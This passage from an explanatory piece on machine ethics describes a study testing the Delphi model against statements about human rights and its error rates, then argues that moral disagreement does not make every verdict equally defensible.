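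Jiang and her colleagues also relied on a principle as well as their workers' verdicts. They assumed that everyone should have every human right, and counted any disagreement by Delphi as an error. They tested it with 8,094 statements that combined 38 rights with 213 kinds of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people or people from places such as North Korea. The share fell to 0.2% when the statements said that people *should* have the right, so some of the original answers may have described how the world is rather than how it should be. The team then collected new human labels for questions on which Delphi had done badly, which reduced the 1.3% to 0.7%.

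Disagreement doesn't make every answer equally good. Many people get the puzzle about machines and widgets wrong, but anyone can work out which answer is right. Moral questions seldom have such a simple check, and relativists doubt that they all have one correct answer. Still, people can ask whether a verdict depends on a false belief, whether the person giving it has understood the case, and whether they would accept the same treatment themselves. Suppose a survey finds a town evenly divided over whether landlords may refuse to rent to Roma families. A chatbot's developers would learn something about the town, but they would not have to train the chatbot to present the refusal as one of two reasonable views.
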